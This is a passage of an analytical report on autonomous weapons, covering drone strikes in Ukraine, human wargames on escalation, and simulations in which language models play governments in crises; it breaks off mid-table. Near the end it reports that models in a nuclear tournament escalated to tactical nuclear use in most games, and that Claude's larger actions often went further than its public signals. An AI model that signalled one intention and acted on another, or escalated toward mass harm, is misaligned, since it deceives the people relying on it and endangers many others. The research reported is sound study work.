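Nobody seems to have watched the attacks. Crews flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and found a couple of dead soldiers and one truck, according to Tom's Hardware. Piloted drones and artillery were also killing people along that front, so the autonomous drones may not have killed these soldiers. Nobody can tell from the bodies how the software picked its targets, or what happened to the drones that hit nothing. The only on-the-record account comes from a man who makes and supplies the technology. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account, and Small Wars Journal doubts that it will, because Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

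"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. If he meant this literally, people had already made the most important decision by treating everyone in the area as a legitimate target. The software then had to find people or vehicles, but did not have to tell soldiers from civilians. McAuliffe also questions whether the drones selected their targets, because some reports describe them as preprogrammed, and a drone that flies to a preprogrammed point has not selected a target.

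"Swarm" may also be the wrong word for the ten drones. If they cut every radio link, including those with each other, they could not coordinate and would have been ten separate weapons searching the same area, which is much less than a fully autonomous force.

### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence service describes the Russian V2U as a loitering munition with artificial intelligence, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. McAuliffe dates its reported first use to early 2025. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer inside, and by late 2025 they were recovering versions without the external communications equipment that an operator would need.

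A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chooses its own targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a different Russian drone without one might have been flying a programmed route. The V2U's computer and camera make it more likely that it can look for targets, and McAuliffe concludes that its systems allow it to select and attack them without an operator. That conclusion about the drone's capabilities doesn't establish whether a V2U chose any particular target, how often it chose correctly, or how large an area its crew told it to search.

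Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, believes that Russia has been using the V2U to train its targeting software. If so, some of the attacks were partly experiments. He became more worried when he found that a Molniya, a simple drone that Russia produces in large numbers, also had a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

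On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on accounts from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic specialists. They said the drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. One of their computers was unencrypted, and the specialists found on it pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

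This evidence is much better than that for Libya or Chasiv Yar, because the code bears directly on what the software was looking for. But nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers from two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the hardware was its own, though this confirmation did not cover the software. Meduza points out that the reporters did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

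People had decided that petrol stations were worth attacking, and operators had sent the drone to a particular one. The software was supposed to pick the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* reports that Russia destroyed more than 150 petrol stations in three months, using larger Geran-2 drones.

Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a human selected it and the software only chose where to strike, which McAuliffe calls a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. If the target was the tank, the software selected it. The code would help settle this if it showed whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank it saw in a yard on the way. If so, the drone was selecting targets in the full sense.

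The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached the propane tanks. The deaths resulted from poor flying, not from the software mistaking people for a target. A direct hit on a tank might have killed more people. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the software had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. A simulated street may have lacked the clutter of a real one, which would make this a case of distribution shift, but nobody has shown that the difference caused the crash.

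Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, a narrower claim than many headlines made. Rzeczpospolita reported that she made this claim conditional on the findings being confirmed.

### How common such attacks are

Beskrestnov said in autumn 2026 that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of these Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. His description covers drones that navigate by landmarks and work without constant contact, so some of them may not choose their own targets. He also described a drone that flew from Crimea and found a specific target in a Ukrainian port by itself.

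Ukraine has made a similar claim about its own weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said the drone was not in mass production. According to Meduza, no deaths from these strikes had been reported by late August. If both governments' statements are accurate, both armies have used weapons that select their own targets, though not against other weapons of that kind.

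The largest figures come from organizations with something to sell or promote. Auterion, a drone software company, claims about 6,000 autonomous strikes, but the meaning of that figure depends on what the company counts as autonomous. If it includes attacks in which an operator marked the target and the software flew the last stretch, most of the 6,000 could be semi-autonomous. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in less than a year, but the starting number is unknown, so this could mean hundreds of strikes or tens of thousands. McAuliffe estimates that drones with such functions are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used, and adds that no reliable count exists.

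The Ukrainian ministry says a human still decides on every strike, and its rules require people to verify targets in the final stage. Fedorov's drone in Crimea is hard to reconcile with this unless the ministry treats tests as exceptions. Russian officials define human control more loosely. McAuliffe writes that they emphasise being able to alter or deactivate a weapon, or to limit the types of target it may attack. A Molniya without an antenna cannot be recalled or switched off after launch, so people can control it only through limits set beforehand.

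### Machines against machines

Interceptor drones come closest to a contest between machines, because they destroy other drones in the air. Usually, a radar or other sensor detects an incoming drone, a crew decides to attack it, and a pilot flies the interceptor towards it. On some models, software completes the last part of the chase. The attacking drone typically navigates automatically to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so people have chosen the targets on both sides.

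Russia's newer drones can select their own targets. When a Ukrainian crew sends an interceptor after a Molniya that is searching for propane tanks, a person still operates the interceptor, but the Molniya is choosing its target itself. Nothing published suggests that the Molniya detects its pursuer or reacts to it.

An army could easily be tempted to let interceptors choose their own targets, because attacks come in waves and leave crews little time. Most small objects flying low over a front line have nobody aboard, so the moral objection is weaker than for a weapon that hunts soldiers. The main difficulty would be friendly fire. Many of Ukraine's own drones fly in the same airspace, and a drone that operates without a radio to avoid jamming can't answer a friendly interceptor's query. The Patriot crew faced the same problem in 2003 when the Tornado's transponder failed.

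Assaults by robots alone are less autonomous than they look. The 28 Ukrainian robots used near Lyman kept soldiers out of danger, but people were steering them. No public evidence shows that the Russian drones they met were choosing targets themselves.

Coordination between drones is also at an early stage. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets a human crew set a zone in which a group of drones looks for enemy positions. The company has tested the software with up to 25 drones, but a typical mission uses three, one to look and two to drop bombs. The drones can't evade enemy fire. They coordinate to some extent, but they don't adapt to the enemy, and a fully autonomous force would have to do both.

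In July 2026, Fedorov predicted that autonomous attack systems would eventually lead to "battles of autonomous drones controlled by artificial intelligence", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*. He had better access to Ukraine's secret programmes than any outside analyst, and he still placed such battles in the future.

### Reported failures

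| Failure | What happened | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | A Molniya failed to get round a building in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians | Detailed, with a date and place, but from Ukrainian investigators (The Insider, Rzeczpospolita) |
| Failure to explode | Several Russian drones with targeting computers landed largely intact | Good: reporters saw and photographed two of them (Meduza) |
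| Link lost to jamming | Ukrainian operators often lose contact before impact | First-hand, from a former operator, but without figures (Business Insider) |
| Link lost without jamming | Steep dives cut the Hornet's satellite connection | The same former operator (Business Insider) |
| Drones disabled by jamming | The Koral jamming system neutralised Haftar's drones in Libya | A UN panel's finding, without technical detail (Rešlová) |
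| Wrong target or friendly fire | No confirmed public case of a drone that chose its own target and hit the wrong one | Weak: neither army has a reason to publicise one |

The table can't show how reliable these weapons are, because the failures that become public aren't a representative sample. The enemy can recover a drone's computer if the drone fails to explode, since a successful strike destroys it. If a drone with no video link attacks the wrong thing in an empty field, even its owners may find no evidence of the mistake. Small Wars Journal makes the same point about investigations of unlawful attacks, which normally depend on operator logs and video.

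The absence of friendly fire is the least informative part of the combat record, because drones that search for fuel tanks in a city behind enemy lines have few chances to hit their own side. An interceptor that chose its own targets over a crowded front would have many more.

### A war already under way

Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for years before either army used these weapons. The drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was part of a long campaign, and nobody could separate any effect it had on how Ukraine fought from the effects of the other attacks in the same weeks. In peacetime, three civilian deaths from another state's drone would have forced a government to decide within hours whether the strike was deliberate and how to respond.

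Ukrainian and American investigators also took about seven weeks to explain publicly what the software had been doing, which would have been far too late for two governments still trying to avoid a war.

The war in Ukraine has come closer to a first clash between two states' autonomous forces when drones have crossed into countries at peace with Russia. In September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, Poland called for consultations with its allies, and no wider fighting followed. That fits the view that governments tolerate losses of machines more easily than losses of people. But there is no sign that the drones chose their own targets, and NATO pilots and commanders decided when to fire.

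## Wargames played by people

Organisers of a wargame can give several groups of officers the same crisis, tell only some groups that a crew has died, and compare the orders they give. Real events don't allow this comparison. Nobody can rerun the night Russian drones entered Poland, this time with pilots aboard, to see whether Poland and its allies would have reacted differently. Many wargames about autonomous weapons are less controlled and follow the players through one imagined war, so they are better at producing ideas than at testing them.

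### RAND's game in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reports on a game of the looser kind. Wong outlined the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Her team wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if both sides made decisions at that speed. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons.

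The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has published a summary of the moves. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised China's commanders. This had little effect, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. American and Japanese warships, with their missile defences in fully autonomous mode, then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China watched the exercise but took no other action.

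China next followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. It sank a Japanese cargo ship that had no crew.

Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their autonomous submarine-hunting aircraft, which also had no crews. Nobody had died so far, but the American and Japanese players decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China retaliated with an all-out missile attack on the two fleets near the Senkakus. Despite their missile defences, the fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The game ended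 there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

### Speed or misunderstanding

One of RAND's main findings is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Its summary doesn't link this finding to a particular move, and none of the moves is an obvious example. People seem to have had time to discuss the blockade, the submarine campaign and the sinking of the submarine. Speed may have mattered within a move. For example, an automatic weapon might have shot down the submarine-hunting aircraft before anyone considered how Tokyo and Washington would react. The fleets' missile defences also had to fire within seconds, but by then both sides had chosen to fight.

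The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives two other causes. First, the American side could not tell whether the blockade, a single ship outside a single port, was a warning, a test or a mistake. Second, China may have considered the uncrewed cargo ship and aircraft low-risk targets because nobody would die, but attacking them led directly to the loss of its submarine. This was inadvertent escalation in the ordinary sense, and it could have happened with slow weapons.

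The foundation considers advisory software like Laoshi less dangerous. It expects the risk of escalation to be limited because a person stays in the loop, but concedes that the person may not understand the advice. The blockade illustrates this problem. If a commander follows advice he can't explain, his opponent is even less likely to understand the commander's actions.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If speed was the main cause, slower weapons or automatic pauses could have prevented the missile attack. If the main cause was misunderstanding, the two governments needed a way to ask each other what the blockade was for, and China's commanders needed an AI that could identify that purpose.

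RAND also reports that players used the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, as some theorists had expected. The exercise near the Senkakus shows how this could fail, because China didn't react to the autonomous missile defences and its next move was a blockade. One attempt in one game proves little, but such signals are also hard to verify. An outsider can't see a setting in a ship's software, so China would have had to trust what its opponents said about it.

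RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment. In Leys's Korean crisis, by contrast, replacing American soldiers with robots makes South Korea doubt the alliance.

### Who decides and who is exposed

According to the foundation, RAND explained the escalation by who makes the decisions and who is on the battlefield. Escalation is less likely when people decide and most of the forces at the front are machines, because people have time to intervene and a government has less reason to retaliate for a lost machine than for a lost crew. It is much more likely when machines decide and most of the forces at the front are people, because the software can act before anyone stops it and the losses are human. The United States and Japan were close to the safer arrangement and China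 to the more dangerous one, since China left many decisions to AI but had modernised slowly and still sent crews into battle.

The safer arrangement gave China the initiative, so China chose when to escalate and the United States and Japan reacted. This could plausibly happen outside the game too, because officials who want to understand a move before they answer it take longer than software, and a side that is trying hard to avoid escalation leaves the next step to its opponent. A government that expected to lose the initiative this way might hand more decisions to machines, even if it agreed with RAND about the risks.

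But the moves fit RAND's explanation only loosely. The United States carried out the first attack, against the carrier's link to Laoshi. The side that kept people in charge was also the first to kill anyone. Human decision-making may have delayed the deaths but did not prevent them. China might also have kept the initiative because the scenario made it the dominant power or because its players were bolder, and a single game isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

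Neither side relied mainly on a fully autonomous force, in which machines both make the decisions and do the fighting. By RAND's reasoning, the speed of machine decisions makes an unwanted attack more likely, but the absence of crews makes it less harmful.

### Robotic vehicles as bait

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a second RAND game, which simulated a much smaller battle. American and Russian forces fought at the level of a company, which usually has 100 to 200 soldiers. The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop wargame so that players could use remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Participants played a baseline game and then a game with AI. The rules covered the new vehicles' strengths and weaknesses, including their vulnerability to jamming.

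Remotely operated vehicles did worst, with weaknesses that an opponent could easily exploit. Crewed and fully autonomous vehicles were less vulnerable. If real battles went the same way, commanders with remotely operated vehicles would want to make them autonomous, for much the same reason that Ukrainian and Russian engineers have put targeting computers on drones.

The players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait. As bait, a vehicle drives towards the enemy to draw fire that reveals the enemy's position. This is sensible in a war, because losing a machine is better than losing a human scout, but it would be much riskier before a war. The commander who sends the bait wants the other side to shoot, and an automatic weapon might do so without anybody deciding that it should. A minister in the commander's capital might then hear only that the enemy had fired first,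 and not that the vehicle was expendable.

Tarraf and colleagues wanted to bring soldiers and engineers together to work out what the vehicles should be able to do. They did not study how governments would respond to such an incident. The game is therefore evidence that people will take risks with machines, but it does not show what happens afterwards.

### The loss of a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses this contrast to introduce a theory that governments show more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, because they feel less practical need to weaken their rival's forces and are less angry. The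 two incidents fit the theory but can't establish it, since Russia might have reacted more strongly to any second shootdown.

He therefore designed a game in which he varied only the aircraft. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams of three to five, and Lin-Greenberg assigned the participants at random. Each team played a group of American planners at an air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. Four teams heard that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three heard that it was an MC-12 plane whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

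None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team agreed. Of the four, one moved its future flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and planned to send fighter escorts. A third raised the alert level of American forces, and the fourth proposed a show of force.

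The teams that had lost a crew were more willing to take risks, but they still tried to limit the damage. One chose to strike a single missile site from friendly airspace. Another picked military hangars because it thought few people would be hurt. The third planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

Seven teams are too few for most statistical methods, but all three teams in the crewed group recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg treats the games mainly as evidence of how people reason.

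Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and none talked about punishing Katunia. The other teams used angrier language, but discussion in all the teams was mostly practical. The players wanted to prevent another attack, protect America's reputation and avoid a war. The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would encourage Katunia to attack again, perhaps targeting an aircraft with people aboard.

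The game can't show whether the crew's presence or their deaths made the difference, because the two went together. Lin-Greenberg separated them in a survey of 158 American military officers. Some read about the loss of a drone, and others about the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of the drone than to the loss of the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

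The price of the aircraft doesn't seem to explain the difference. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned the price. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump likewise stressed that nobody was aboard.

Of the studies with human players, Lin-Greenberg's game and survey best support the view that machine losses restrain retaliation. They concern remotely piloted aircraft, but the result should carry over to autonomous ones, since neither kind has a crew to avenge. It is less clear whether the result would carry over from the loss of one unarmed aircraft to the loss of a whole force. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones. A state that lost several hundred armed drones in an hour might also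 lose its ability to defend a coast, which could give it a strong practical reason to hit back even if nobody was angry.

RAND's game in East Asia is consistent with this limit. Japan and the United States hunted for submarines after losing the cargo ship, and decided to kill only after they had lost aircraft as well. They then retaliated against a crewed target. A government can answer the loss of a machine in kind only if it can reach an enemy machine, so the restraint may be more reliable when both sides have many machines.

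### More shootdowns, milder responses

If governments forgive the loss of a drone, their rivals have less reason to avoid shooting one down. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges this, and in another of his wargames, players were more willing to attack a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, he argues that drones produce "more but milder conflicts". According to a critical review by Alnajar, of Kennesaw State University, officers in a survey reported in the book were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone than a crewed Su-25 that posed the same threat.

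Alnajar's main objection is that Lin-Greenberg never combines the two effects to work out the total risk. Leys didn't do this for uncrewed patrols either. If states shot down five times as many drones as they would crewed aircraft in the same situations, the chance of each shootdown leading to a wider war would have to fall by more than 80 per cent before the total risk went down. The survey doesn't show that real shootdowns would increase fivefold, and nobody has measured the fall in the chance of war, so the total risk could rise or fall.

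The same problem applies to an autonomous force, perhaps more severely. When selecting another drone to shoot down, a drone's software might not account for how the other government would react unless its designers had programmed it to. That would lead to more clashes without making each one milder.

The review also makes the evidence for restraint in real crises less clear. In the February 2018 clash over Syria, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after losing an F-16, even though the pilot survived. This fits Lin-Greenberg's survey, in which officers reacted strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot lived. But the clash began with the loss of an Iranian drone, so the loss of an uncrewed machine may provoke little anger and still draw people into places where they can be shot at.

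### When a machine kills by mistake

In Leys's imagined crisis on the Turkish border, doubt about whether a weapon malfunctioned helps governments avoid a war. American national security experts were less forgiving in a survey experiment reported in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022). They considered an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops, and thought retaliation was more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

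The finding is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's results about drones. People seem to respond more mildly to the loss of a machine than to the loss of people, but more harshly when a machine kills people by mistake than when a person does. One possible reason is that they blame an officer's mistake on the officer, but a weapon's mistake on the government that chose to deploy it. A rival might also fear that every other weapon with the same software will make the same mistake.

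Neither study tests a battle that begins with one machine attacking another, though a battle between autonomous forces could begin that way. The absence of casualties should favour restraint, but distrust of the rival's software might weaken it. The experts' answers suggest that if the battle then killed people on a passing ship, a claim of malfunction could make matters worse. Those answers do not show that a government would retaliate, since an expert can think retaliation is deserved and still advise against it.

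In their other survey experiment, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This reluctance would be useful if the intelligence was wrong, as it was when Petrov's warning system reported five missiles, but dangerous if a real attack was coming. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* similarly suggests that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it, but describes the evidence so far as "nascent" at best.

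The experts' caution looks like the opposite of the automation bias that Hawley found in Patriot units. Samotin (2026) calls premature distrust of a system's output "algorithm aversion" and notes that there is still little evidence on how armed forces actually work with AI. An expert answering a survey can easily be sceptical, but a missile crew with one minute to act may follow the system's recommendation. Both reactions could therefore occur in the same war, with a government distrusting its AI's advice about whether to fight after its crews had trusted the software that fired the first shot.

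### Not knowing the rival's software

The only one of these experiments that followed a crisis through several rounds found that AI had little effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Organisers divided them at random into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it.

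Purple's moves followed a script and became more violent in each round, whatever the players did. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange with cruise missiles, killing four of Green's military advisers and as many as 20 of Orange's troops. In the last round, Purple attacked Green directly, hitting targets that included Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

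CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups on most measures. The groups used similar combinations of diplomatic, economic and military pressure, chose similar levels of escalation in the first round, and later gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The experiment's design does not fully support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. It could show whether uncertainty about the rival's AI mattered, but not whether the AI itself did. CSIS acknowledges this gap by recommending further games that include a rival with no AI.

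The sample was also too small to rule out important differences. Suppose 30 per cent of all such experts would choose a military strike when they knew the rival's capabilities, but 60 per cent would when they did not. With the players split evenly into groups of 14 or 15, the experiment would miss that difference more than half the time. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

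The only significant difference came in the last round. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left room for a settlement, while players who did not know preferred a harder conventional attack, which they justified as "escalating to de-escalate". This supports the theorists' worry that secrecy about software makes a crisis more dangerous. But CSIS made at least six comparisons. If none of the differences was real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about 26 per cent. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

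The players had to decide whether to attack the sensors, communications, decision-making systems or weapons in Purple's military network. In discussion, some who knew about Purple's AI wanted to attack the decision-making systems to slow the crisis down. Players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would make bad algorithms worse by leaving them with old information. Jamming an autonomous force could also leave it with old information, like the submersibles in Leys's last crisis that could not receive news of the ceasefire.

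The study offers little evidence on whether states show more restraint in retaliating when they lose machines rather than people. Purple's first strike had already killed people, and the organisers did not compare it with a strike that destroyed only machines. The players also assumed that human leaders would stay in charge. That is reasonable for a cabinet deciding whether to start a war, but in a battle between autonomous forces, the weapons would already be making lower-level decisions themselves.

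### Time, invention and human players

People can't play a flash war at its real speed. Lin-Greenberg's teams spent 30 minutes on one decision. In that time, machines responding every ten seconds, as in the illustrative exchange, would have responded 180 times. A wargame's organisers can only tell the players that a hundred drones fired while they were talking. RAND's finding about speed would partly reflect the game's rules if those rules made autonomous weapons respond quickly and aggressively.

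The machines in these wargames are also invented. Laoshi did not exist, so its puzzling blockade was presumably a person's idea of how an AI might behave. In the game by Tarraf and colleagues, the designers could make an autonomous vehicle vulnerable to jamming because they knew about jamming, but they could not include a weakness that nobody had discovered, like the one that let a poor Go player beat KataGo. Wargames are therefore least informative about failures caused by unexpected interactions between two programs.

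Even a game about a real type of weapon depends heavily on such assumptions. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a wargame about long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. The drones looked useful for surveillance, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow water of the Taiwan Strait. These findings can help a navy decide what to buy, but they are little help in predicting how China would respond if it found one of the drones before a war.

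Wargames may also make people more aggressive than they would be in office. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timelines can encourage players to take risks. Organisers often add to the pressure, as CSIS did with a script that ensured Purple would escalate and required players to recommend a military response after the first strike. We can't infer how often a real government would use force from the proportion of players who chose it under those conditions. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because both groups faced the same pressure.

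Using officers as players can also make a game understate the pressure to escalate. Officers who joked about a lost Predator did not have to answer to a parliament or to voters. A president who had promised to defend an island might find it much harder to ignore the destruction of the drones guarding it. Lin-Greenberg accepts that civilian leaders may give more weight to public opinion than officers do.

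Most of the evidence also comes from American participants, who may not react as the other government in a battle would. American officers have a large air force and may accept the loss of a drone more easily than officers whose country has only a few. Lin-Greenberg and CSIS both recommend games with players from other countries.

Repeating a game with different players would show which results depend on who is playing, but experienced officers and officials have little time to spare. Language models can repeat a game as often as needed, and researchers at Stanford have used them as well as people to play a US–China crisis in which an automatic weapon misfires.

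## Simulations in which language models make the decisions

To have a language model play a government, researchers write a *prompt*, a text that gives the model a role, describes the state of the world and usually lists the actions it may choose. The model replies with a choice, often with reasons. A control program then works out the consequences, adds them to the description and sends the updated description back to the model for the next turn. Researchers usually give each action an *escalation score*, low for a peace offer and high for a nuclear strike, so they can compare many runs without reading every transcript.

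### An automatic weapon misfires near Taiwan

The Stanford experiment has an advantage over most others because people also played the same crisis, separately from the models. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during an imagined stand-off in 2026 between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

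In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as accurate or inaccurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, every team learned, whatever it had advised, that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The organisers also randomly varied whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and the teams planned a response.

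China's posture changed what people recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The experiment compared groups of only about 24 teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is still uncomfortable, because ideally experts would give an inaccurate weapon much less freedom than an accurate one.

Most teams also acted aggressively after the misfire, including 94 per cent of those that had been aggressive in the first move and 65 per cent of those that had started by de-escalating. The misfire can't fully explain this, since some of these teams faced a China that was trying to escalate. But the players represented the country whose weapon had misfired, and causing the accident evidently didn't make most of them conciliatory.

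Lamparth and colleagues then gave the crisis to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model wrote the discussion among six imaginary advisers and then their decision. They ran each set-up 80 times. Of the 21 possible actions across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models did not behave more like people on this measure.

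Counting how many actions the models and people had in common obscures the differences on the most important actions. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. It became more likely to fire when the prompt included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. However, all three models were more likely than people to choose to hold fire unless fired upon.

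This experiment gave mixed results on whether language models are more aggressive than people, though later papers sometimes cite it as proof that they are. The models became more aggressive when they wrote a longer simulated discussion before deciding. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level and took GPT-4o past it. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less aggressive by changing the length of the discussion.

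The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed in their conversations, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. These models were therefore a bad substitute for any particular cabinet, where a new president or defence minister can change the decision.

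### Eight countries and 27 actions

Many later researchers adapted the simulation that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues designed for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how it worked. In each run, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, and a language model summarised the consequences for the next day. The actions scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so one nuclear attack could cancel out 30 peace initiatives in the total score.

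All five models that Rivera's team tested escalated at first, some of them suddenly. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one not trained using people's ratings of a model's answers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare outliers. The models are now old, and the experiment matters mostly for its method.

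### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and far more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a dispute that three allies were watching, a race for rare minerals and a reported plan for a surprise nuclear attack.

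On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose an action and a public signal of what it intended to do, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could base its action on the other's action that turn. The actions came from a ladder of 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital. Payne numbered the steps for his own analysis but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

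GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's actions below 200 on Payne's scale matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled. The opposing models had access to the record of past signals and actions but did not adapt. A government that judged such an opponent by how honestly it signalled its smaller actions would have badly underestimated how far it would go.

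### What the 95 per cent means

The best-known result from the tournament is that 95 per cent of the games went nuclear. Summaries differ on whether this means threats or use, because Payne gives the same percentage for both. In 95 per cent of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in the same percentage of games (20 of 21). The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went above 125.

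The upper part of the ladder shows why "use" is not quite accurate.

| Step | What the player does | Nuclear weapon hits the enemy? |
|---|---|---|
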